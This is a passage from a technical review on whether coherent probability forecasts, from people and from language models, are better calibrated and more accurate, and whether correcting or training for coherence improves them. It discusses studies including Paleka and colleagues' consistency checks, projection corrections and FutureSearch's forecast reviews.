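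expected calibration error = Σ w|f − q| ≥ |Σ w(f − q)| = |mean gap| / 2.

By the same reasoning, the calibration part of the Brier score is at least a quarter of the squared mean gap.

GPT-5.4 had an average gap of ten points in *OptimismBench*. If the benchmark's 60 invented scenarios had real outcomes, the model's expected calibration error across all 120 questions would be at least five points, whatever those outcomes were. The first-token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B had an average gap of −26.4 points for a label and its negation, so their calibration error on those pairs must be at least 13.2 points.

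Measuring average bias this way is also more precise than comparing forecasts with outcomes. If 100 unrelated events each have a 50% chance, the share that happen has a standard deviation of five percentage points. In a set that pairs each event with its complement, exactly half happen, so the only noise comes from variation in the model's answers.

The same link holds when the possibilities are divided into k parts. Exactly one part turns out to be true, so if the stated probabilities total S, they are too high by (S − 1)/k on average. The physicians who judged four possible outcomes for a hospital patient gave a total of 164%, so their probabilities were 16 points too high on average. The options traders' probabilities for four price ranges totaled 1.5, which is 12.5 points too high on average, and Jev's for three labels totaled 1.14, which is 4.7 points too high. The same excess means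 less bias per answer when there are more parts. For example, probabilities of 1/9 for each of ten candidates are about one point too high on average.

Comparing an event with its parts is less informative about average bias, because the number of questions whose correct answer is yes depends on whether the event happens. If the parts add up to 0.1 more than the whole, the combined overestimate of the parts exceeds the overestimate of the whole by 0.1. The model could be overestimating the parts, underestimating the whole, or both. Checks that multiply probabilities, such as those for conditional probabilities, have no fixed relation to average bias.

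### What a zero gap leaves open

When a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to 1, the two errors are equal in size and opposite in direction, so they cancel however large they are. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to events that happen 70% of the time and 0.1 to their opposites, which happen 30% of the time. Each pair sums to 1, but the expected calibration error is 0.20. This kind of overconfidence moves the two probabilities equally far in opposite directions, so their sum doesn't change and the complement test can't detect it.

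Gaps can also cancel out across pairs. This happens if a model overlooks the word "not" and answers 0.9 to both versions of some questions and 0.1 to both versions of an equal number of others. At each of these probabilities, the correct answer is "yes" half the time, so the model's calibration error is 0.40.

However, large gaps in individual pairs don't prove miscalibration. Suppose a model answers the plain questions with 0.8 or 0.2, equally often and with perfect calibration, but answers 0.5 to every negated question. The gaps are +0.3 and −0.3. The negated answers are still calibrated, because the negated events happen half the time. But they have lower resolution, which raises their Brier score to 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the plain answers.

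Support theory shows how a judge can pass every complement test and still be badly calibrated. Brenner, Griffin and Koehler (2005), in *Modeling patterns of probability calibration with random support theory*, let support vary randomly from case to case, so that the theory predicts how often events assigned a given probability occur. They use this version to diagnose case-based judgment, in which people rely on evidence about the case at hand and neglect the base rate. For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that a symptom is three times as common among them as among the rest. For a patient with the symptom, a judge who considers only the symptom gives the disease three times as much support as its absence, and so answers 75% for the disease and 25% for no disease. The correct odds of disease are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so the correct answers are 25% and 75%. The judge's complement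 gap is zero, but each answer is off by 50 percentage points.

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian, someone who updates a single probability distribution as evidence arrives, expects to be well calibrated in the long run. This does not guarantee calibration, because the expectation comes from the forecaster's own distribution, which may be wrong. Dawid considered the result destructive for the theory of coherence, plausibly because it implies that a coherent forecaster cannot suspect its own miscalibration, even though real forecasters are often miscalibrated.

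### Evidence from people

Psychologists have long asked whether people who contradict themselves are also badly calibrated. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, compare a coherent but miscalibrated judge to a metre rule that is really 99 cm long, which gives consistent but wrong lengths. They compare an incoherent judge to an elastic rule, which gives inconsistent and generally wrong lengths. They infer that an incoherent judge can't be "systematically well-calibrated". This is true only if "systematically" means on every possible question set, because the model with gaps of 0.3 is incoherent but calibrated on its own set.

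In a 1988 study, Wright and two colleagues found no significant correlation between people's coherence and their calibration. Wright, Rowe and colleagues (1994), in *Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting*, then studied judgments about snooker. Self-described experts were more coherent than self-described novices when they judged the chance that at least one of two events would happen, but a person's degree of incoherence was unrelated to their degree of miscalibration.

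The 1994 result is weaker evidence than it seems. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) object that these experiments had too few participants to detect an ordinary correlation, and that they scored accuracy and coherence differently. The accuracy score squared each error, so errors in both directions counted, but the coherence score averaged signed errors, so opposite errors canceled out. This mismatch could hide a real link between the two, because someone whose probabilities totaled 1.2 on half of the topics and 0.8 on the other half would have received a perfect coherence score.

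Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that incoherence causes miscalibration. Wright, Bolger and Rowe suggest that both could result from poor probability judgment, and cite research in which random error explains much of the miscalibration that psychologists observe. Calibration also depends on feedback. American weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, are very well calibrated for some kinds of weather. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but judge the frequency of different hands no better than other people, perhaps because they have no reason to pay attention. Neither result has much to do with whether people follow the rules of probability.

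General ability is another possible common cause. Weaver and Stewart (2012), in *Dimensions of judgment*, measured intelligence, coherence and accuracy in college students. Intelligence had an average correlation of 0.28 with coherence and 0.17 with accuracy. If it were the only thing connecting the two, they would correlate at about 0.28 × 0.17 = 0.05, so intelligence as measured there could explain only a very small link. Later researchers describe the study in different ways, both consistent with a small positive correlation between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two are related, while Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, list it among the studies that found weak connections.

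#### Superforecasters

Mellers and colleagues used forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community to find people who differed much more in accuracy. Thousands of people forecast political events, and each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Two later surveys compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters from the tournaments and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. The second survey, with 67 superforecasters, 90 ordinary forecasters and 186 undergraduates, included five problems that require Bayes' rule. The table gives the share of each group that came within one percentage point of the right answer.

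| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an engine part cracked, given a positive test? | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Which urn did a black ball come from? | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Does a woman have breast cancer, given a positive mammogram? | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Which jar did a plain cookie come from? | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
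| Does a person have HIV, given a positive test? | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best on every problem, but when they got one wrong, their answers were usually as far off as other people's wrong answers. More of them evidently knew or applied Bayes' rule. The problems supply all the numbers, so they test whether people can do a calculation more than whether their own beliefs are coherent. The groups also differed in other ways. The ordinary forecasters had no training in probability and worked alone, while the superforecasters worked in teams.

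The study is therefore good evidence that accurate forecasters tend to reason well about probability, but it doesn't measure how strongly incoherence predicts miscalibration. Its correlations of 0.08 to 0.25 are between coherence and how consistently participants interpreted phrases such as "likely", or how well they distinguished between such phrases, not with forecasting accuracy. The organisers also chose superforecasters by Brier score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration.

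#### The same topic or a different one

Collins and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 58 students judged the probability of four statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The researchers measured how far each student's answers were from the nearest coherent ones, then adjusted everyone's answers to make them coherent. To test whether the more coherent students were also more accurate, they averaged the adjusted answers of random groups, giving more weight to students whose original answers were more coherent. Because all the answers had already been made coherent, any improvement had to come from the weighting.

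Students' coherence on a topic was a useful guide to their accuracy on that topic, but of little use for predicting their accuracy on others. Weighting students' answers by their coherence on the same topic lowered the average error by up to 21.4% compared with an unweighted average. When the weights came from their coherence on the other 59 topics, the improvement was small at best.

Coherence was also a better guide to accuracy when the four statements on a topic were far apart. Half of the experiment showed them together, and the other half put questions on all the other topics between them. Collins and colleagues explain that someone who knows the answer will give coherent probabilities however far apart the statements are, while someone who is guessing can do so only if they remember their earlier answers. Eliciting a language model's probabilities separately should have the same advantage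 over eliciting them jointly.

Someone who answers 50% to both a statement and its negation is coherent, so they still look like an expert in this test. So does someone who is certain of a wrong answer, such as the wrong astronaut. Weighting answers strongly by coherence improved the average result but occasionally produced a large error, when the most coherent students were confident and wrong.

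### Paleka and colleagues: ten checks on two question sets

The main evidence on language models comes from Paleka and colleagues, who compared coherence with Brier scores. They used nine models from 2024: three GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini versions, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 in three sizes. Most were tested both answering immediately and reasoning step by step first, and each pairing of model and method counts as a separate forecaster. They excluded any forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything, because very bad forecasters could have inflated the correlations. Their charts show 14 forecasters on one question set and 12 on the other.

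The first set had 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and mid-August 2024. The second had 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles, which resolved in July and August 2024. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. For each of ten checks, the researchers built 200 groups of related questions from the platform set and 300 from the news set. They tested o1-preview on only 50 groups per check because it was expensive.

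The table gives the correlation across forecasters between violation size and Brier score. A positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The two numbers in each cell are for the logarithmic-market profit and the frequentist measure. The third column shows whether a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass.

| Check | Rule | Always 50% | Platform questions | News questions |
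|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | passes | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | passes | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | passes | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | passes | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | passes | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
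| Or | P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | passes | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B)P(A given B) + P(not B)P(A given not B) | passes | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
| Separate parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | fails | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A)P(B given A) | fails | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Double conditional | The same for three events | fails | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
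| All ten together | | | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

More coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate overall, but the correlations for single checks range from −0.36 to 0.92. With so few forecasters, much of this variation could be chance. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.60 among 14 forecasters runs from about 0.10 to 0.86, and for −0.36 among 12 it runs from −0.77 to 0.27. The interval for the overall correlation of 0.49 also includes zero. These intervals should be wider, because two versions of the same model aren't independent. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations, so it probably overstates how strongly the conditional check would correlate with accuracy in new models.

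The three checks that a constant answer of 50% fails have an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.28 for the other seven, probably because these three penalise answers that stay too close to 50%. Suppose the true values are P(A) = 0.4, P(B given A) = 0.5 and P(A and B) = 0.2, and the noise formula with d = 0.1 pulls a model's answers toward 50%. It answers 0.42, 0.50 and 0.26. The product of the first two is 0.21, so the model violates the conditional rule by 0.05, though it would pass a negation test on each event. The same pull makes its forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the high correlations for the "and" check don't fit it.

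The simple checks may also have measured variation between runs more than knowledge. On the news questions, o1-mini had a much larger average violation than GPT-4o-mini did without reasoning, both for negation (0.08 against 0.036) and for paraphrase (0.06 against 0.013). On the double conditional, o1-mini did better (0.04 against 0.084). If reasoning makes a model better at combining probabilities but its answers less repeatable, less accurate forecasters could easily score better on the negation check.

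#### General ability

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation could arise because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on the college-level questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined coherence scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.85 on the platform questions and 0.49 and 0.66 on the news questions.

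This is some evidence that coherence measures more than general ability, but it isn't strong. The interval for the MMLU correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.03 to 0.84, which includes 0.62 and nearly reaches 0.85. Removing the effect of ability would also require knowing how closely coherence correlates with MMLU scores. MMLU is an imperfect measure of ability too, and the researchers had to use the closest available score for some forecasters. A coherence score can therefore correlate more strongly than MMLU scores do just because it measures the same general ability better.

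Contradictions probably have little direct effect on the Brier score. Averaging the probabilities from the two framings of a question improves the score by a quarter of the squared gap between them, and the squared gap never exceeds the logarithmic-market profit. For o1-mini, the average profit on platform negation questions was 0.07, so averaging could have improved its score by at most 0.0175 relative to a typical single framing. The forecasters' scores on that set ranged from about 0.17 to 0.23, so most of the differences between forecasters must have another source.

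None of these correlations is with calibration error.

### How near-certainty can look like coherence

Matta and colleagues argue that calibration is unrelated to whether a model's confidence obeys the rules of probability. When they compared three ways to obtain a Qwen model's confidence, they measured calibration on 1,500 factual questions, each asked 16 times. They used a root-mean-square error, which squares the error in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root. They also measured how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

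| Method | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong one | Total confidence in different answers, distance from 1 | Product rule, average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers | 0.778 | 0.559 | 5.055 | 0.060 |
| Token probabilities | 0.700 | 0.596 | 4.132 | 0.268 |
| Share of 16 samples | 0.251 | 0.825 | 0 by design | 0.257 |

The last column comes from questions that need two steps. Confidence on the whole question should equal confidence on the first step times confidence on the second step when the model is given the right answer to the first. Stated numbers look the most coherent on this rule, despite having the worst calibration, because the model claimed near-certainty about almost everything and the product of two numbers near 1 is also near 1. Near-certainty also makes paraphrases agree, with an average difference of 0.025, compared with 0.163 for sampling.

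Sampling uses the whole scale, which leaves room for contradictions. This is why it gave a whole question more confidence than its easier second step in 31% of cases, compared with 4.9% for stated numbers. Someone who chose a method by this check alone would therefore choose stated numbers, which had three times the calibration error of sampling.

The totals lead to the opposite choice. Across the 16 attempts, the model often gave several different answers to the same question and was nearly certain of each, so its stated confidences totaled about 6 on average. At most one of the answers can be right, so the excess over 1 is overestimation. Here again incoherence is exactly linked to miscalibration, and checking the total detects that the stated confidences are badly calibrated, while the checks that near-certainty can pass do not.

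A model can also appear coherent by giving low probabilities if a test counts only totals above 1. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) asked four small open-weight models whether a set of premises implied a statement, and separately whether it implied the statement's negation. The premises may imply neither, so they counted a violation only when the two probabilities of "yes" totaled more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B had an average violation of 0.025, but it reached a clear verdict on only 7.4% of the 204 examples. TinyLlama reached one on 79.4% and violated the rule every time. In forecasting, either the event or its opposite must happen, so the two probabilities should total 1. Two low answers produce a negative gap, which a tester can detect by recording the gap's sign as well as its size.

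#### Do calibration and coherence move apart?

Matta and colleagues also compared pairs of settings, using 200 questions per task. They write in the abstract that common ways of reducing calibration error leave the violations unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. Telling an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average violation of the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144. Only its sensitivity to paraphrases stayed nearly the same (0.498 and 0.488).

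Another comparison fits their conclusion better, because calibration improved while coherence and discrimination got worse. Nvidia trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model further on human preferences. The resulting model had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 against 0.365), but its violations of the product rule were 15% larger. Its discrimination, or ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

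The number of samples changes the results too. When Matta and colleagues used 16 samples per question instead of 4, the average calibration error of six models fell by 22%, while the differences between paraphrases grew by 16%. They take this as a sign that the contradictions come from the models, not from sampling noise. But the models were the same in both cases, so the change came from the method. If four samples give four different answers, each answer gets a confidence of 25%, but if 16 samples give 16 different answers, each gets about 6%. Small samples therefore push confidence up, which worsens calibration and can also hide differences between wordings.

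Comparing models doesn't settle the matter either, because only five models in the study's appendix have results for calibration and both two-step checks. Across these five, calibration error correlates at 0.35 with violations of the product rule and at −0.51 with the share of cases where the easier step got less confidence. With so few models, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero. The study is convincing evidence that a model can pass some coherence checks with terrible calibration, but it doesn't show that coherence and calibration are unrelated in general.

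### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. Paleka and colleagues found high correlations between incoherence and Brier scores, as did Andrews and Sarkar, whose stock-return tests gave a correlation of 0.91. A correlation with the Brier score can come entirely from resolution rather than calibration. Researchers who measured calibration itself found no link in the snooker experiment, and Matta and colleagues found a link that changed with which coherence check they used.

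The range of ability in a sample also affects how strongly coherence correlates with accuracy. Mellers and colleagues point out that earlier studies rarely compared groups with very different skills, which may be why they found weak associations. Paleka and colleagues compared models from Llama 3.1 8B to o1-preview, a much wider range of ability than in a class of students. For two leading models of similar ability, a small difference in coherence scores probably predicts accuracy less well than these correlations suggest.

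A correlation between models also can't show a user which of one model's answers to doubt. That requires comparing answers, and the evidence from people and models agrees fairly well on this comparison. Students who contradicted themselves on a topic tended to be wrong about it, and Potash found that a language model's larger contradictions came with larger errors on the same item. Both results partly follow from arithmetic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right.

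A contradiction means different things for different kinds of question. Collins and colleagues distinguish two ways coherence can be linked to accuracy. In some tasks, following the rules of probability is what makes an answer right. Their example is a fictional island with two species of turtle, where 2,858 participants had to work out probabilities from given gene frequencies. The stock-return forecasts, Potash's items and the superforecasters' five problems are largely of this kind, so a strong link is unsurprising. On factual questions, coherence is only a clue that someone knows the answer, and it can fail because a model that has learned a misconception well will repeat it however the question is worded. A 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, cited by Paleka and colleagues, found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on questions that invite common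 misconceptions.

Forecasts about politics or technology fall between these two cases, because a forecaster needs both the rules of probability to combine events and some knowledge of the events. This may be another reason why the conditional checks in Paleka and colleagues' study predicted accuracy better than the negation check did. A model has to judge how A and B are related to give consistent probabilities for A, B given A, and both together, but it can pass the negation check just by subtracting the probability of A from 1.

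## Does making forecasts coherent make them better?

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. The total score can therefore be improved without knowing anything about the events. However, the guarantee covers only the total score and only certain corrections, and most practical attempts to make forecasts coherent don't fully meet these conditions.

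### The domination theorem

The theorem applies to proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. Absolute error is not proper, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects an error of 0.48 from saying 0.6 but only 0.47 from saying 0.65.

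Predd and colleagues add up the scores for all the events in a set and call the total the penalty. For any continuous proper scoring rule, they prove two things:

- For every incoherent set, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible outcome.
- For a coherent set, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

De Finetti began this line of work with squared errors. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that later proofs also cover continuous scoring rules that don't simply add up the scores of separate events. He replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that no weaker condition would suffice.

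### Finding the better forecast

Suppose a model gives separate probabilities for when a bridge will open: 0.6 for the first half of 2027, 0.5 for the second half, and 0.2 for later or never. These add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Projection replaces them with the nearest coherent set. Measured by squared differences, the nearest set is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which is 0.1 less for each answer.

| When the bridge opens | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
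|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Second half of 2027 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Later or never | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The error falls by 0.03 in every row, which is the squared distance between the two sets of answers (3 × 0.1²).

The reason is easiest to see by treating the three answers as the coordinates of a point in space. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. A forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from the corner for the outcome that occurs. If the projection lands inside the triangle, the line from the original forecast to its projection meets the triangle at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, projecting then reduces the error by the squared length of that line, whichever outcome occurs. If the projection lands on an edge, the improvement can be larger for some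 outcomes but is never smaller.

For k options whose probabilities total 1 + e, projection subtracts e/k from each answer, as long as no answer falls below zero. This reduces the average squared error per answer by e²/k². With two options, the reduction is a quarter of the squared complement gap, the same as from averaging two framings. The guaranteed improvement is small unless the incoherence is large. An excess of 0.3 over three options is an obvious contradiction, but removing it improves the Brier score by only 0.01.

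### A better total can include worse answers

The correction lowers the first answer from 0.6 to 0.5. If the bridge does open in the first half of 2027, the squared error of that answer rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The total error still falls because the other two answers were also too high, and lowering them reduces their combined error by 0.12. That reduction doesn't help someone who only wants to know about the first half of the year. For this person, the correction helps on average only if the true probability is below 0.55, the midpoint between the old answer and the new one.

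The theorem can't guarantee that each answer improves, because coherence doesn't determine which answers are wrong. The 0.6 may have been exactly right, with the whole excess coming from the other two answers. Projection would still lower it, because it spreads the correction evenly across all three.

Other ways of making the answers coherent have no such guarantee. Normalization, a common one, divides each answer by the sum of the answers. Here it gives 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15. If the bridge opens in the first half of the year, the total squared error is 0.462, slightly worse than the original 0.45.

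The right correction also depends on the scoring rule. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, explain that each proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance, and that moving to the nearest coherent forecast by that measure is guaranteed to improve the score by at least the distance moved. For the logarithmic score, this move lowers the log-odds of all three answers by the same amount, which gives about 0.482, 0.383 and 0.134. A correction chosen for one rule may not improve the score under another.

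### Correcting and weighting human judgments

Before Collins and colleagues did so, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) corrected people's answers by projection and gave more weight to the more coherent people. In the two studies in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, they asked forecasters for extra judgments about related events so that they could check coherence, and improved on a simple average of the forecasts by up to 30%.

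Weighting also helps with people who answer 50% when they mean they have no idea. Someone who gives 0.5 to each of four exclusive options is a distance of 0.5 from the nearest coherent set, which is 0.25 for each. Under one weighting formula, e^(−5 × distance), this person counts for 8% as much as a perfectly coherent one. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied weighting to nearly half a million estimates by about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election, and it improved accuracy over coherent adjustment alone.

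*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested both methods on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common twelve traits were in each tribe and which of the traits a captured man had, then judged the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

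Half of the analysts used a standard technique for comparing hypotheses that they had learned in training. Their four probabilities totaled 1.77 on average, compared with 1.54 for the other half. When the analysts judged whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities summed to about 1 in both groups, as support theory and the noise model predict.

| Treatment of the answers | Average absolute error |
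|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| Projection | 0.15 |
| Projection, then averaging over all 50 analysts | 0.09 |

Projection alone reduced the error by 35%, or about one standard deviation, and adding averaging raised the reduction to 61%. The more incoherent group improved about twice as much as the other (1.37 standard deviations against 0.69). Weighting the average by coherence did slightly worse than a plain average. Mandel and colleagues suggest that weighting works better for questions of fact, where coherence is a clue to who knows the answer, whereas everyone in the tribe task was given all the information.

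These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence of what the analysts knew. Mandel and colleagues also projected random numbers between 0 and 1, and the error fell from 0.33 to 0.21, almost the same percentage reduction as for the analysts. Four answers that total about 1.65 are too high by 16 percentage points on average, and projection removes this bias whether or not the answers reflect any knowledge. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have had an error of 0.135, lower than the analysts' 0.15 after projection. Of the treatments in the table, only averaging over the group beat this uninformed answer. Averaging also brought the ranking of the four tribes closer to the correct one, which it didn't do for random numbers.

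Normalization had an error of 0.13 in this experiment, slightly better than projection, although it lacks the theorem's guarantee. Projection never makes the total squared error worse, but another method can still do better on a particular problem, and this experiment included only one.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tried a similar correction on a language model. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates logically related ones and asks the same model each question separately. It then adjusts the answers until a bettor could no longer make a guaranteed profit from them, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. For negation, this means averaging the log-odds that the two framings imply for the event.

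The system's forecasts can still be incoherent, even on the check it uses. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system combines the first two answers and returns about 0.55 for the original question. For the first paraphrase, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the system to its own output, up to four times for negation and paraphrase. They tested only a few checks because the cost rises quickly. They estimated that using all ten checks would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four, even with the small model in their experiments, GPT-4o-mini.

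The table gives results on questions from news articles. Violations are average logarithmic-market profits, and lower is better in every column. For total probability, the later rounds used new related questions.

| Correction | Violation of the corrected check | Average violation over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 (negation), 0.013 (paraphrase), 0.015 (total probability) | 0.030 | 0.185 |
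| Negation, one round | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, one round | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase, four rounds | 0.003 (negation), 0.001 (paraphrase) | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability, one round | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.172 |
| Total probability, four rounds | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

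Every correction improved coherence on its own check but had mixed effects on other checks and on accuracy. After four rounds of negation correction, the average violation of the conditional rule had risen from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score had worsened. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method brings no reliable gain in accuracy or on the checks it doesn't correct. This is a fair summary of the table as a whole, but the total-probability correction did improve both. They had expected that correction to improve accuracy and coherence on all checks, because it makes the model take a second event into account. The runs were preliminary and used only one base model, so they don't provide enough evidence to confirm this.

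The worse scores don't contradict the theorem. ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the corrected answer to the original question, and that answer can become less accurate even if the set as a whole improves. This is likely if the model answers negated questions less accurately than plain ones, as GPT-5.1 did in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. If the correction were a simple average of the two implied probabilities, a Brier score of 0.204 would mean that the negated questions scored at least 0.223, compared with 0.185 for the plain ones. The researchers also corrected the answers under the logarithmic rule but measured accuracy with the Brier score, so the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee that even the set as a whole improves.

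### Repairing forecasts for plausibility

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports better results with a broader idea of consistency in its 2026 study *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. The study compared nine agents based on Claude and GPT models, using 1,430 yes/no questions that had already resolved. The agents researched each question in a frozen copy of the web from before the outcome. Each forecast took several minutes and cost about a dollar.

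FutureSearch says that leading agents rarely break the rules of probability outright, so it looks for subtler problems. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that Russia invades Austria. These numbers are coherent, but they imply an 87.5% chance that Austria is among the targets if Russia invades any such country. A sensible repair would raise the first number a little and lower the second a lot.

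A language model reviews each agent's forecasts in date order, looks for such tensions and revises the numbers, using only questions the agent could already have seen. The consistency score is the average number of percentage points by which the review changes a forecast. It ranged from 0.96 for the most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, to 2.04 for the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency score distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

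The revised forecasts had better Brier scores for every agent, with improvements from 0.0003 for Opus 5 to 0.0031 for Sonnet 5. The improvement was statistically significant for four of the nine agents: Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.0026), and two agents built on GPT-5.5 (0.0027 and 0.0017). The forecasts that the review changed improved by an average of 0.0048. Less consistent agents generally gained more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The gains are small in absolute terms, but 0.003 is about the difference between second and fourth place on the company's leaderboard.

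This is good evidence that reviewing related forecasts can improve them, but weaker evidence that making them coherent does. Since the Austria forecasts were already coherent, the theorem implies that any revision of them must score worse in at least one possible outcome, such as an invasion of Austria. The revision helps only because such an invasion is very unlikely, which we know from facts about the world rather than the rules of probability.

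The consistency score therefore partly measures how far an agent's forecasts are from the reviewing model's own estimates. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents whose forecasts differ more from its estimates will tend to be less accurate, and moving their forecasts toward those estimates will help them more. Both correlations could arise this way even if each agent's forecasts were consistent with one another. FutureSearch could test this by having the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones. If accuracy improved just as much, consistency would explain little of the improvement.

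FutureSearch argues that individually reasonable forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if their errors are coordinated, which it says takes effort. However, a single mistaken belief could easily produce coordinated errors. An agent that overestimates the chance of a ceasefire will probably also overestimate the chances of a prisoner exchange, a summit and the lifting of sanctions.

FutureSearch is also evaluating its own method on its own benchmark, using its own definition of consistency, though it lets readers inspect every revision for five of the nine agents. Some of the agents share an underlying model, so they aren't nine independent cases, and even nine independent cases would leave a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.97 around the correlation. Opus 5, which had the best scores, has a more recent training cutoff than the others. FutureSearch looked for signs that Opus 5 knew the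 outcomes and found none, but calls the result provisional. It recommends the measure for questions that resolve in decades, although all the questions in the study resolved within weeks or months.

### Training models to be coherent

A developer could also train the model to be coherent, so that its forecasts need no later correction. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty. This requires no outcomes or human ratings, and the penalty changes smoothly with the model's answers, so even small improvements in coherence lower it.

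However, the penalty doesn't favour the coherent set that projection would find. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.4. The penalty disappears if the answers become 0.8 and 0.2, but also if they become 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1. The theorem shows that projection improves the score, but training can make the model coherent in other ways. The model could learn to treat all possibilities as equally likely, or to give confident answers that agree with one another but are unrelated to the truth.

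Dragonevskiy observed both failures. He trained copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer factual questions, penalizing some for contradictions between a statement and its negation and between two question formats. The median profit from bets on negations was 0.003 for the penalized copies, compared with 0.331 for copies trained only on the facts. But in two of the four runs, the model lost accuracy as it became coherent. On questions that required a chain of comparisons, the penalized copies averaged 70% correct, compared with 95% for the unpenalized copies.

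In his next experiment, he added a Brier penalty on the statements in the bets that he knew to be true or false, so that training favored coherent answers that were also accurate. He also used a smaller betting penalty in the main runs and kept the version of the model from each run that did best on accuracy and coherence on separate questions. The first three rows below give averages over ten runs.

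| Training | Profit from negations | Profit across question formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
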